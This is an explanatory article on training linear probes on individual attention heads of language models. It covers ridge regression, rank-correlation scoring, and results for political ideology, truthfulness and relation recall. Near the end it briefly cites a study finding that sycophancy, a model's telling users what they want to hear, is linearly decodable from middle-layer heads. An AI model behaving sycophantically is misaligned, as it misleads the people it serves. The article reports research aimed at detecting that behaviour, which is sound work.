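# Linear probes on individual attention heads: ranking heads by how well they predict a concept, and what the ranking can show

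## What is an attention head, and what does a probe read from it?

A large language model contains hundreds or thousands of small components called attention heads. For every piece of text the model processes, each head computes a short list of numbers. To learn where in a model they can find information about a concept, researchers record these numbers for many prompts, then train a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the concept from the numbers of a single head. They repeat this for every head and rank the heads from most to least predictive.

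The concept can be almost anything for which each prompt has a label. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) studied political ideology in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They gave three open models one prompt for each of 552 US politicians and measured how well a probe on each head could predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a number from about -1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) that political scientists estimate from votes in Congress.

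### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, whose chat version is one of the three models that Kim and colleagues probed, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result to that vector.

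*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream for a token is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Later layers compute from this sum, but the stream itself does no processing.

Each layer makes two kinds of addition. The attention heads go first, working side by side. Then comes the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), a small neural network that works on one token's vector at a time. Write r for the stream at some token as it enters a layer with 32 heads, and the layer's update is:

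r_new = r + (W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W₃₂x₃₂) + MLP(r + W₁x₁ + … + W₃₂x₃₂)

Here x₁ is the head activation of head 1, the short vector that the head produces. W₁ is that head's output matrix, whose weights turn the short vector into one as long as the stream. The MLP's input includes what the heads have just added. Kim and colleagues write the layer in the same form and note that it omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that doesn't affect the argument here.

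After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are the model's only output. A chatbot produces a reply by repeating this process, one token at a time.

### One head, at one token

The MLP processes each token's vector separately, so only the attention heads move information between tokens. Kim and colleagues prompted Llama-2 for a statement by a named politician and began the answer with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". Llama-2 works from left to right, so a head's activation at the final token, "that", can draw on every token in the prompt, but its activation at "2019" can't draw on "said".

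The head computes how much to take from each available token. It multiplies the stream at "that" by one matrix of learned weights to get a vector called the query, and it multiplies the stream at every available token by another matrix to get a key for each token. It then scores each key against the query by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the products. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, called attention weights. A head "attends to" a token when that token's attention weight is large.

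What the head takes from each token is a separate matter. A third matrix shrinks each token's stream from 4,096 numbers to 128, and the result is that token's value vector. The head activation is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the last token of the surname, 0.3 to "politician" and 0.1 to "that", and the first entries of these tokens' value vectors are 0.5, 0.1 and -0.2. The first entry of the head activation is then 0.30 + 0.03 - 0.02 = 0.31. The head computes the other 127 entries with the same three weights. The output matrix then expands the 128 numbers back to 4,096, and the layer adds the result to the stream at "that".

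A high attention weight on a word doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself was relevant, because the value vectors come from the stream, and by the middle of the model the stream at a word also holds other information. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's models. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to a stray "a" in an unrelated phrase, because an earlier head had copied Zambia-related information from the name of a Zambian charity into the stream at that "a". When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. So in the prompt about the politician, a head could in principle pick up facts about the person from any token after the first mention of the name, but it could pick them up from the comma after "2019" only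 if they had already been copied there.

The architecture does not limit a head to one concept, and Luger and colleagues also found a single head in an early layer with at least three unrelated functions. It attended between the two parts of a year such as 1776 (which the model splits into "1" and "776"), between the fragments of a long word, and from one line break to the previous one.

### Why researchers can take heads one at a time

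Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a stream of 4,096 numbers, the same dimensions that Touvron, Lavril and colleagues give for the original 7B model in *LLaMA* (2023). Each head activation therefore has 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. The model has 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads, so one probe per head makes 1,024 probes.

In the model's code, all the heads in a layer share one output matrix. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) lists Llama-2's as having 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The software joins the 32 head activations end to end into a vector of 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers and multiplies once, because one large multiplication runs faster than 32 small ones. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix. If the large matrix is split into 32 blocks of 128 columns, one for each head, the sum of the 32 separate products equals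 the single large product exactly.

That identity lets a researcher speak of "the contribution of head 18", but it doesn't make the heads otherwise independent. A head in layer 15 reads from a stream to which 448 heads and 14 MLPs in the 14 layers below have already added. If that head predicts ideology well, it may have combined the relevant information from the pieces it gathered, or it may have copied something that another component finished several layers earlier. The activation the probe reads would be much the same in either case.

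### Where the probe reads

A probe can read from a head at several points. Kim and colleagues read the vector after the attention step and before the output matrix, following Li, Patel and colleagues, who did the same in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to look for heads that distinguish true answers from false ones. This vector is x in the notation above, and it has 128 numbers per head per prompt. The probe therefore receives the blend of value vectors but not the attention weights that produced it.

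Reading before the output matrix loses nothing that a linear probe could have found afterwards. A probe on the longer vector Wx computes a weighted sum of its 4,096 entries, but each of those entries is itself a weighted sum of the 128 entries of x, so some set of 128 weights on x gives the identical prediction. What the earlier reading point saves is coefficients. With 552 politicians to learn from, fitting 128 of them is a much more comfortable problem than fitting 4,096. (Probes that penalise large coefficients can still score a little differently at the two points, since the output matrix stretches some directions more than others.)

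The next choice is which token's activation to use, since every head produces one at every token of the prompt. Most studies of this kind keep only the activation at the final token. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which probes models for the direction of cause and effect, gives the usual justification that the final token is the only position with access to all the others and that the model produces its next token from the state there. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), which replicates and extends the ideology work, reads the same position so that the probe gets the full context of the politician's name before the model has generated anything.

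The ideology prompts all end in the same token, "that". Its starting vector is the same whether the prompt names Ilhan Omar or Rand Paul, so any difference between the two in a head's activation at "that" must come from the name, and attention must have carried it there. Li and colleagues used question-and-answer pairs, in which the final word varied with the answer, so differences in activation could also come from the final word itself.

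The final token can draw on all the earlier ones, but it needn't hold much of their information. In a chat model, it may not even be part of the message, because these models wrap each message in fixed formatting tokens. In Qwen3, the last of these is a line break. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that moving its probes, which were meant to tell short-term from long-term choices, from that line break back to the last token of the choice itself raised accuracy at the best layer from about 93% to 99.2%. These probes were trained on the residual stream, not on single heads, and the text of the choice more or less stated the label, so the gain may well be smaller elsewhere. Still, a low score at the final token could mean that the information is a few tokens earlier.

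### What a probe is

A probe is a model trained to predict a label from a network's activations while the network itself stays as it was. The researcher runs each prompt through the network, stores the activation, attaches the label, and fits the probe to the stored pairs. A linear probe is the simplest sort. It gives each of the 128 numbers in x its own coefficient, multiplies and adds up:

ŷ = θ · x

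where θ is the list of coefficients and ŷ the predicted label. For a yes-or-no label such as true or false, Li and colleagues pass this sum through a function that squeezes it into a probability. For ideology scores, Kim and colleagues use the sum as it stands, fitting θ by ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) and judging it by how well it puts politicians it wasn't trained on in the right order. The label needn't even describe the text. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) it is how people responded to the same reasoning problems.

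The method came from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers, or probes, to successive layers of networks that classify images. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

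Each layer computes its output only from its input, so deeper layers can't contain more information about the picture than the picture itself. Alain and Bengio explain that a probe can still do better on deeper layers because it measures how accessible information is, rather than how much of it there is. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. Both contain the lion, but a person can easily recognize it only in the photograph. Similarly, a head activation with a bad probe score may still contain the concept in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

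A more flexible probe might extract more than a weighted sum, but a weighted sum is easier to fit reliably. Alain and Bengio note that fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, and differences between layers (or heads) aren't caused by luck in the fitting. The coefficients θ are also useful because they define a direction in the space of activations, with liberal politicians towards one end and conservative ones towards the other.

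The more ambitious reason for using linear probes is the hypothesis, which many researchers believe, that networks represent important concepts as directions. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) gives this as the rationale for linear probes. The architecture offers some support, since heads and MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of the rescaled stream, so later layers can pick up anything that a weighted sum can pick out. Kim and colleagues reasonably call the hypothesis "often underspecified" and adopt a testable version, in which a concept counts as linearly represented if linear probes predict it accurately and more flexible probes do no better.

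That version is about prediction, though, and a probe can predict well for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-reading network before training, when its weights were still random and it couldn't yet read digits. The probes' error still dropped from 8% to 2% over the layers, because random mixing had made the digits easier for a linear classifier to separate.

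A concept is "decodable" from a head if a probe can recover it from the head's activation, and "used" only if that information affects what the model goes on to write. A probe can show that a concept is decodable but, as Nourji says of his own results, not that it is used. Showing use requires experiments that interfere with the model.

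## How are heads scored and ranked?

A head's score measures how decodable a concept is from that head. Kim and colleagues compute it for political ideology with a procedure simple enough that others have repeated it:

1. Write one prompt for each of the 552 politicians and look up each politician's DW-NOMINATE score.
2. Run each prompt through the model once and store the activation of every head at the final token.
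3. Split the politicians at random into two halves (or "folds") of 276.
4. For each head, fit a ridge probe on one half and use it to predict the scores of the other half. Compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and true scores, which is 1 if the predictions put the politicians in exactly the right order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Then swap the halves and repeat.
5. Average the two correlations to get the head's score.
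6. Sort the heads by score.

A seventh, optional step averages the predictions of the best heads.

### Prompts, labels and activations

The 552 politicians are the president and the members of the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021). The House accounts for 449 of them (435 original voting members, 6 non-voting delegates and 8 changes of seat) and the Senate for 102. Kim and colleagues chose this Congress because it came before the September 2022 cutoff for Llama-2's pre-training data, so the model could have learned about its members from text written while they were in office.

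In every prompt, the user's message is "Generate a statement by [NAME], a politician in the United States." The assistant's reply begins "In 2019, [NAME] said that" and stops there. The model doesn't have to finish the sentence, because the researchers only need the activations it computes while processing the prompt. When Nourji repeated the procedure for three earlier Congresses, he changed the year in the prompt to the year each Congress began.

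The template labels the two parts USER and ASSISTANT. Vicuna's chat format uses the same labels, but Llama-2 and Mistral were trained on chats with different markers. Anyone repeating the procedure has to decide whether to convert the template for each model, and should report the choice.

The label is the score on the first of DW-NOMINATE's two dimensions. The probes don't use the second, which captures divisions such as region and race. Nourji takes the scores from Voteview, a public database of votes in Congress.

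Storing every head's activation at the final token, "that", gives 552 × 1,024 activations of 128 numbers each for Llama-2, or about 72 million numbers. At four bytes each, they take up about 290 megabytes. The rest of the ranking needs only these numbers and the labels.

### Fitting the probe

For each head, ridge regression finds the 128 coefficients θ that minimise

L(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ · xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

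Here xᵢ is the head activation for politician i, yᵢ is that politician's DW-NOMINATE score, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The first term is the squared error over the training politicians. The second term penalizes large coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is useful because 276 politicians aren't many for fitting 128 coefficients. Without it, a probe could fit the scores in the training half closely by relying on small accidental differences between those politicians, and then predict the other half's scores badly.

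Setting the derivative of L to zero gives the solution directly:

θ̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X is a table with one row for each training politician and one column for each of the 128 numbers, y is the list of the politicians' scores, and I is the identity matrix. Llama-2 has 1,024 heads, and each head requires one solution for each half, which makes 2,048 in total. Each solution requires solving 128 equations in 128 unknowns, so computing them all is quick even on a laptop.

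The formula has no intercept, a constant added to every prediction, and it uses the activations at their original scale. The ridge routine in the Python library scikit-learn, however, includes an intercept by default. Anyone who wants to match Kim and colleagues' numbers exactly can check their code on GitHub for an intercept and for any rescaling of the activations.

The intercept probably makes little difference to the ranking of heads, because adding the same constant to every prediction doesn't change their order. Also, the 552 prompts differ only in the name, so their activations probably share a large component, which a probe without an intercept can use as its constant. Rescaling could matter more, because it changes the penalty's effect.

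### Why one λ treats heads differently

Suppose that a head activation were a single number x. The ridge solution would then be

θ̂ = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

Without the penalty it would be Σxy / Σx². If s² stands for Σx², the sum of the squared activations over the training politicians, the penalty multiplies the coefficient by

s² / (s² + λ)

At λ = 1, a head with s² = 0.5 keeps 0.5/1.5, or 33%, of its coefficient, and a head with s² = 100 keeps 100/101, or 99%. Over 276 politicians, these two values of s² correspond to typical activation sizes of about 0.04 and 0.6.

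A real head activation has 128 numbers, and the same shrinkage happens along 128 perpendicular directions, each with its own s². The penalty barely shrinks the probe's weights along directions in which the activations are large, but shrinks them strongly along directions in which the activations are small.

Suppose two heads hold exactly the same information, but all of the second head's activations are ten times smaller, so every s² is a hundred times smaller. If two relevant directions have s² values of 10,000 and 50 in the first head, the probe keeps practically all of the coefficient along the first direction and 98% along the second. In the second head the values are 100 and 0.5, and the probe keeps 99% and 33%.

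Because the two coefficients shrink by different proportions, the balance between the two directions changes, which can change the order of the predictions and therefore the Spearman correlation. Shrinking both by the same proportion would make all the predictions smaller but leave their order and the correlation unchanged. The second head will score worse than the first if the suppressed direction helps to tell liberals from conservatives, and better if that direction mostly holds noise.

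That difference in score would come from the scale of the activations, and it would be a poor guide to what the heads do in the model, because the output matrix can enlarge a small activation before the layer adds it to the residual stream.

Kim and colleagues correct for scale in a later experiment, in which they steer the model by adding each probe's direction to its head's activations. They first multiply the direction by the standard deviation of those activations. The ridge formula has no similar correction. A researcher could add one by dividing each head's activations by their standard deviation before fitting, or could choose a separate λ for each head using only the training half.

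Kim and colleagues set the penalty λ to 1 for every head. They tried seven values from 0 to 1,000 and compared the best head's score at each. In Llama-2, that score was 0.818 with no penalty, 0.854 at λ = 1 and 0.843 at λ = 1,000. The score was also highest at λ = 1 in Mistral, and in Vicuna it was 0.0004 lower at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.1.

A penalty of 1,000 does little harm because the order of the predictions depends only on the proportions of the coefficients, not their size. When λ is much larger than s² in every direction, the coefficients become tiny, but their proportions approach those of Xᵀy. The top score is therefore not very sensitive to λ. This comparison covers only the best head at each setting, so heads further down the list could still change places.

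Kim and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network, in place of ridge regression. The best head's score went from 0.854 to 0.855 in Llama-2, from 0.846 to 0.838 in Mistral and from 0.861 to 0.872 in Vicuna. Llama-2 and Mistral therefore comfortably meet the researchers' test for a linear representation, and Vicuna meets it if a gain of 0.011 is small enough to ignore.

### From predictions to a score

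Spearman correlation compares two orderings. Rank the politicians from most liberal to most conservative by their true scores, then rank them again by their predicted scores, and let d be the difference between a politician's two ranks. For n politicians with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here is an example with five politicians:

| True score | Predicted score | True rank | Predicted rank | d² |
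|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.4 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The d² column adds up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The probe has swapped the two most liberal politicians and the two most conservative ones. Both swaps cost the same, although the second pair of predictions is twice as far apart as the first. (If there are ties, the tied politicians share the average of their ranks, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.)

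In the real procedure, each half of the data gives one correlation over 276 politicians, and the head's score is the average of the two. Pooling all 552 predictions into a single correlation would mix predictions from two different probes, one trained on each half. If one probe tended to predict slightly higher values than the other, pooling would disturb the order even if each had perfectly ordered the politicians it made predictions for.

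Training each probe on only half the politicians probably lowers the scores a little. With five folds instead of two, each probe would train on about 440 politicians. Training on half the data affects every head, so it should change the ranking less than the scores. Using the same random split for every head also makes sense, so that no head gets an easier test.

The scores form the head map, a 32 × 32 table for Llama-2, and sorting them gives the ranking. Kim and colleagues appear to number both layers and heads from 1, since their list for Mistral includes a head 32, which wouldn't exist if the count started from 0. Most code counts from 0, so it would label their top head in Llama-2, head 18 of layer 15, as head 17 of layer 14. Nourji used the same λ, number of folds and correlation measure, and his best head in Llama-2 also scored 0.854.

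### Order without distance

Since ρ depends only on ranks, it stays the same under any change to the labels or the predictions that preserves their order. If we cube the five true scores in the example, they become −0.216, −0.064, −0.001, 0.064 and 0.343. Their ranks are still 1 to 5, and ρ is still 0.8.

R², another common score for regressions, does depend on distances:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

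where ȳ is the average true score. It is 1 if every prediction is exactly right and 0 if the squared errors add up to as much as they would if the probe had predicted the average for everyone. On new data it can also be negative. For the five politicians above, R² is 0.66.

Kim and colleagues trained a fresh set of probes to predict the cube of each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, and computed both measures:

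| Model | Spearman, original | Spearman, cubed | R², original | R², cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.854 | 0.842 | 0.821 | 0.613 |
| Mistral | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.832 | 0.601 |
| Vicuna | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.830 | 0.626 |

Cubing the scores squeezes moderates together and leaves the extremes far apart. A score of 0.2 becomes 0.008, while 0.8 becomes 0.512. If an activation varies roughly in proportion to the original scores, a weighted sum of its numbers can't follow this curve, so the probe gets the distances wrong and R² falls. It can still get the order right. The Spearman correlations change slightly because the new probes have different coefficients. If the researchers had kept the old predictions and cubed only the labels, the correlations wouldn't have changed.

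They also tried a transformation that doesn't preserve order, sin(10y), which goes through about three full waves between −1 and 1. The best Spearman correlation in Llama-2 then dropped to 0.551.

Ignoring the distances between scores is reasonable for ideology, because DW-NOMINATE comes from a statistical model of votes, and the step from 0.1 to 0.2 may not be the same amount of conservatism as the step from 0.7 to 0.8. But because rank correlation ignores these distances, a high value can't show that an activation varies in proportion to the label. R² is better evidence for that, and it is about 0.2 higher for the original scores than for the cubed ones in all three models.

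### When other scores give a different ranking

Other researchers have used different scores, even for the same task. Zhang uses the same prompts and ridge formula but ranks heads by R² on a validation set, which contains examples kept out of training. Nourji also ranks heads by "sign accuracy". He doesn't define the term, but it presumably means the share of held-out politicians whose predicted score has the correct sign.

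To see how these scores can disagree, take the same five politicians, with true scores of −0.6, −0.4, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and three made-up heads:

| Head | Predicted scores | Spearman | R² | Sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.06, −0.04, −0.01, 0.04, 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 100% |
| B | −0.3, −0.5, −0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 100% |
| C | −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.06 | 60% |

Heads A and C tie for first on rank correlation. Head B has by far the highest R². A and B tie for first on sign accuracy, and C is last.

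The probe on head A puts the politicians in the right order, but its predictions are ten times too small. A ridge penalty can shrink predictions this way when a head's activations are small. Ranking by R² therefore puts such heads at a disadvantage, which using rank correlation instead partly removes.

Head B's predictions are on the correct side of zero and roughly the right distance from it, but they are poorly ordered within each side. In recent Congresses, the two parties form separate clusters, and much of the variation in DW-NOMINATE comes from the gap between them. A head can therefore have a high R² even if it captures little besides that gap.

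Head C's predictions have the right order and spacing, but each is 0.5 too high. This error is unlikely when the training and test politicians come from the same Congress. It is more plausible when a researcher applies a probe trained on politicians to another kind of text.

Sign accuracy is the coarsest of the three. If many heads put nearly all politicians on the correct side of zero, they will have almost the same score, and their order will depend on a few politicians near zero. The accuracy a probe can reach without learning anything also depends on the data. In the European Parliament that Nourji studied, 57.1% of the members have positive scores, so a probe could reach 57.1% by always predicting a positive number. A constant prediction would not score above zero on rank correlation.

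Nourji measures how similar the head rankings are between different legislatures, and reports that his results with sign accuracy are "qualitatively consistent" with those from rank correlation. This agreement is reassuring, but the two scores could still put different heads at the top.

For yes-or-no labels, such as the true and false answers that Li and colleagues used, a head's score is usually the accuracy of a logistic probe. The probe estimates the probability that an answer is true, and it is correct if that probability is above 50% for a true answer or below 50% for a false one.

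Accuracy depends on where the probabilities fall relative to the 50% threshold. Suppose a probe gives two true answers probabilities of 45% and 40%, and two false answers 30% and 20%. Its accuracy is only 50% because it classifies all four as false, even though both true answers got higher probabilities than the false ones. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher output than a randomly chosen false one, which is 1 in this example. AUC would rank this head above one whose probe gives some false answers higher outputs than true ones, even if that probe is more accurate because its outputs are centred on 50%.

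Rank correlation seems the best of these scores for finding heads that order politicians by ideology, since the arbitrary scale of the activations affects it least. R² is more suitable if the predictions will later serve as measurements, because then it matters whether a senator at 0.7 gets a prediction of 0.7 or 0.07. Lists of "top heads" based on different scores aren't directly comparable. The 32 heads that Zhang selects in Llama-2 may differ from the 32 that Kim and colleagues select, even if the activations are identical.

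### Averaging the top heads

Once they have the sorted list, Kim and colleagues combine the heads at the top of it. If T is the set of the K highest-scoring heads, the combined prediction for politician i is

ŷᵢ(K) = (1/K) Σ ŷᵢ(h), summed over the heads h in T

where ŷᵢ(h) is the prediction from head h. Suppose that a politician's true score is 0.4 and that three heads predict 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.43, which is closer than two of the three. Averaging helps to the extent that the heads make different errors, which then partly cancel.

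Kim and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 512 and settled on 32, which gave the highest rank correlation in Llama-2 and Vicuna. In Mistral, 8 heads did slightly better. The benefit over using a single head was small. In Llama-2, the correlation rose from 0.854 for the best head to 0.870 for the top 32.

Heads whose predictions vary more have more influence on the average, even though all heads are weighted equally. If one head's predictions range from −0.07 to 0.07 and another's from −0.7 to 0.7, the second head will largely determine the order of the averaged predictions, even if both have the same rank correlation. The scale of a head's predictions therefore affects the average, although it didn't affect the head's own score. Converting each head's predictions to ranks before averaging would give the heads equal influence, but the result would no longer be in the units of DW-NOMINATE.

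## Which heads have come out on top, and for which concepts?

Researchers have ranked attention heads by how well they predict truthfulness, political ideology, flattery of the user and several other concepts. The best heads are usually near the middle of the model, and many others often score almost as well. The best score varies a lot, even between two groups of politicians in the same model.

### Truthfulness

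Li and colleagues probed the attention heads of LLaMA-7B, one of Meta's first LLaMA models, for truthfulness. They used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and several false answers, which made 5,918 question-answer pairs. They trained one logistic probe per head on four-fifths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, about 1,184 pairs.

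The best probe, on head 18 of layer 14, classified 83.3% of the test pairs correctly. In every layer, many heads did no better than chance. Li and colleagues put chance at 50%, but the questions have on average 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones, so a probe that always predicted "false" would be right about 56% of the time. The best probe beats that by about 27 percentage points.

Li and colleagues report that the probe was 40 points more accurate than LLaMA-7B's own answers to the questions, and they take this as a sign that the model has information that doesn't reach its output. But the probe has an easier task, because it only needs to recognize a true answer that someone else has written. It may also have trained on other answers to the same questions, since the researchers describe splitting the question-answer pairs at random, not the questions.

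### Members of Congress

For the ideology of US politicians, the high scores are much more common. Kim and colleagues found that many or most of the heads in roughly layers 10 to 20 had a rank correlation of around 0.8. The best heads were only slightly better:

| | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head | layer 15, head 18 | layer 16, head 3 | layer 24, head 8 |
| Score of the best head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
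| Score of the tenth-best head | 0.837 | 0.826 | 0.849 |
| Top-ten heads in layers 14 to 18 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Average of the top 8 heads | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.885 |
| Average of the top 32 heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Average of the top 512 heads | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.863 |

The prompts may explain part of the contrast with truthfulness. Only the name changes between the ideology prompts, so any head that brings information about the name to the final token could score well. The TruthfulQA pairs differ in topic, length and wording, so most of the variation in a head's activations is probably unrelated to whether the answer is true.

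Which head ranks first means little when the scores are this close. Vicuna's best head is in layer 24, three-quarters of the way through the model, but head 20 of layer 17 scores only 0.002 less. A different random split of the politicians could easily put the layer 17 head first.

The group of heads near the top is more stable. Vicuna and the chat version of Llama-2 come from the same base model, trained further on conversations by different developers. Four heads are in both models' top tens: head 26 of layer 14, head 11 of layer 16, head 20 of layer 17 and head 5 of layer 26. Two random sets of ten heads out of 1,024 would share about 0.1 heads on average. Many of the most predictive heads therefore seem to have stayed near the top after the further training.

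Head numbers can only be compared between models that share a base model. Mistral's developers trained it separately, so its head 3 doesn't correspond to head 3 in Llama-2. For the same reason, it is a coincidence that the best head for truthfulness in LLaMA-7B and the best head for ideology in Llama-2 are both number 18.

### Earlier Congresses and the European Parliament

Nourji repeated the procedure on Llama-2 and on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. He added three earlier Congresses and the European Parliament that sat from 1999 to 2004, whose members came from 15 countries. The European scores come from the political scientists Hix, Noury and Roland, who applied the NOMINATE method to votes in that parliament. Nourji kept the prompt almost the same, but described each person as "a politician in the European Parliament", and he trained new probes on the European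 members. The best head in each model scored as follows:

| Legislature | Members | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress (2019–2021) | 552 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 106th Congress (1999–2001) | 543 | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 107th Congress (2001–2003) | 546 | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.798 |
| 108th Congress (2003–2005) | 540 | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.809 |
| European Parliament (1999–2004) | 695 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

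The method works about equally well for all four Congresses, but much less well for the European Parliament. Nourji points out that the age of the data can't be the main reason, because the earlier Congresses cover the same years as the European data. A shortage of examples can't be the main reason either, since each European probe trained on about 347 members and each probe for the 116th Congress on only 276.

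Overfitting explains some of the difference. Nourji compared the best head's correlation on the politicians used to train its probe with its correlation on held-out politicians. For the 116th Congress, the training correlation was higher by 0.023 in Llama-2, 0.010 in Llama-3.1 and 0.019 in Qwen-2.5. For the European Parliament, the gaps were 0.133, 0.075 and 0.169, in the same order.

Adding these gaps to the scores in the table gives a rough estimate of how well the probes fitted their own training data. In Llama-2, the estimate is about 0.55 for the European Parliament and 0.88 for Congress. The European probe therefore ranked even its own training examples poorly, so most of the shortfall must have a cause other than overfitting.

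Nourji suggests several explanations. The models have probably read less about individual members of the European Parliament than about US senators and representatives, and much of the text about them isn't in English. The European left–right dimension may also differ from the American liberal–conservative one that dominates English text. The first explanation fits his finding that US politicians' names predict ideology fairly well even when the prompt only asks the model to spell them backwards.

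The party system may matter too. Party membership alone predicts much of the order of the members of Congress, but the European Parliament has many party groups, so knowing only whether a member is on the left or the right predicts less of the order there.

It isn't clear why Llama-3.1 does so much better than the other two models. Nourji considers its broader multilingual training, but notes that Qwen-2.5 also had broad multilingual training and scored only 0.458.

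### Relations between things

Large differences also appear between concepts of the same kind. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) tried to predict which relation a sentence expresses between two things, such as "part of" or "constellation", which links a star to its constellation. They used 16 relations and four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

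The prompt contained the sentence with blanks in place of the two names, followed by the start of the completed sentence. The researchers took each head's activation just before the second name, when the model has to recall it. They passed each activation through that head's output matrix, selected the 3,000 most informative numbers for each relation from all the heads together, and trained one linear probe on them rather than a separate probe for each head.

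With five relations to choose from and five training examples of each, the probe was right up to 91.09% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With all 16 relations, the average F1 score was between 66.81% and 72.13%, depending on the model. F1 is high only if the probe finds most examples of a relation and rarely assigns that relation to other examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 scores for individual relations ranged from 39.76% for "part of" to 99.24% for "constellation".

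The probe's precision on a relation, the share of its predictions of that relation that were correct, tended to be low when the relation had many possible answers. "Part of" has many, for example, while "constellation" has few. Precision also tended to be low when the same pair of things often had other relations too. Popovič and Färber suggest that a model may represent such relations in overlapping directions, which would be hard to separate with a linear probe.

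The probes probably don't rely mainly on telltale words, although that would be a simpler explanation and precision was also higher for relations whose example sentences used similar words. The researchers measured how much each token influenced the probe's prediction and compared this with how characteristic the token was of the predicted relation. The average correlation between the two was only about 0.1.

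### How people answer reasoning questions

The label in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* is the share of people who answered each question correctly. The 433 questions are about everyday situations. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The 142 participants were right 71% of the time on average, and their accuracy varied widely between questions.

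The researchers mainly studied Google's Gemma-4-12B, which is larger than the models in the ideology work, and repeated the analysis on 14 others. They selected heads by activation patching rather than by probe score, replacing a head's activation with the one from a slightly different prompt and measuring the change in the model's answer. A head counted as sensitive to content if changing "painting" to "mountain" had a larger effect through it than changing "north" to "south", and as sensitive to abstract relations if the opposite was true.

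The researchers then trained a linear probe on each selected head's activation at the last token to predict human accuracy on each question, leaving that question out of the training data. Together, the ten most content-sensitive heads gave significant predictions within 8 of the 11 question categories. Content-sensitive heads also predicted accuracy better than equal numbers of abstraction-sensitive heads, with an R² that was 0.064 to 0.108 higher when six or more heads of each kind were used.

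In a second set of questions, the wording within each group was the same except for one object. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly said it would still get colder if the stove was turned on, but less than 1% said so about stew. Content-sensitive heads also predicted these differences, which is stronger evidence because only the object varied. However, the researchers chose the heads before probing them, so the results don't show which heads in Gemma would have ranked first by probe score.

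### Why the middle layers?

In most of the rankings, the top heads are in the middle of the model, although researchers use the word "middle" loosely. Li and colleagues found the most information about truthfulness in early to middle layers. Nourji's best scores for Congress were in middle to upper layers, and those for the European Parliament were in middle layers. Kim and colleagues also found the middle-layer pattern in Gemma-2-2b, a smaller model from a different family. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that a small number of heads in the middle layers best predicted sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

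One reason may be that a head can only move information that earlier layers have already computed. Heads in the first layer receive little more than the separate tokens of a name. According to earlier research summarised by Popovič and Färber, models build up information about a person or thing at the last token of its name, mostly in the middle to late layers. A head in an earlier layer therefore has less information to move from the name to the final token.

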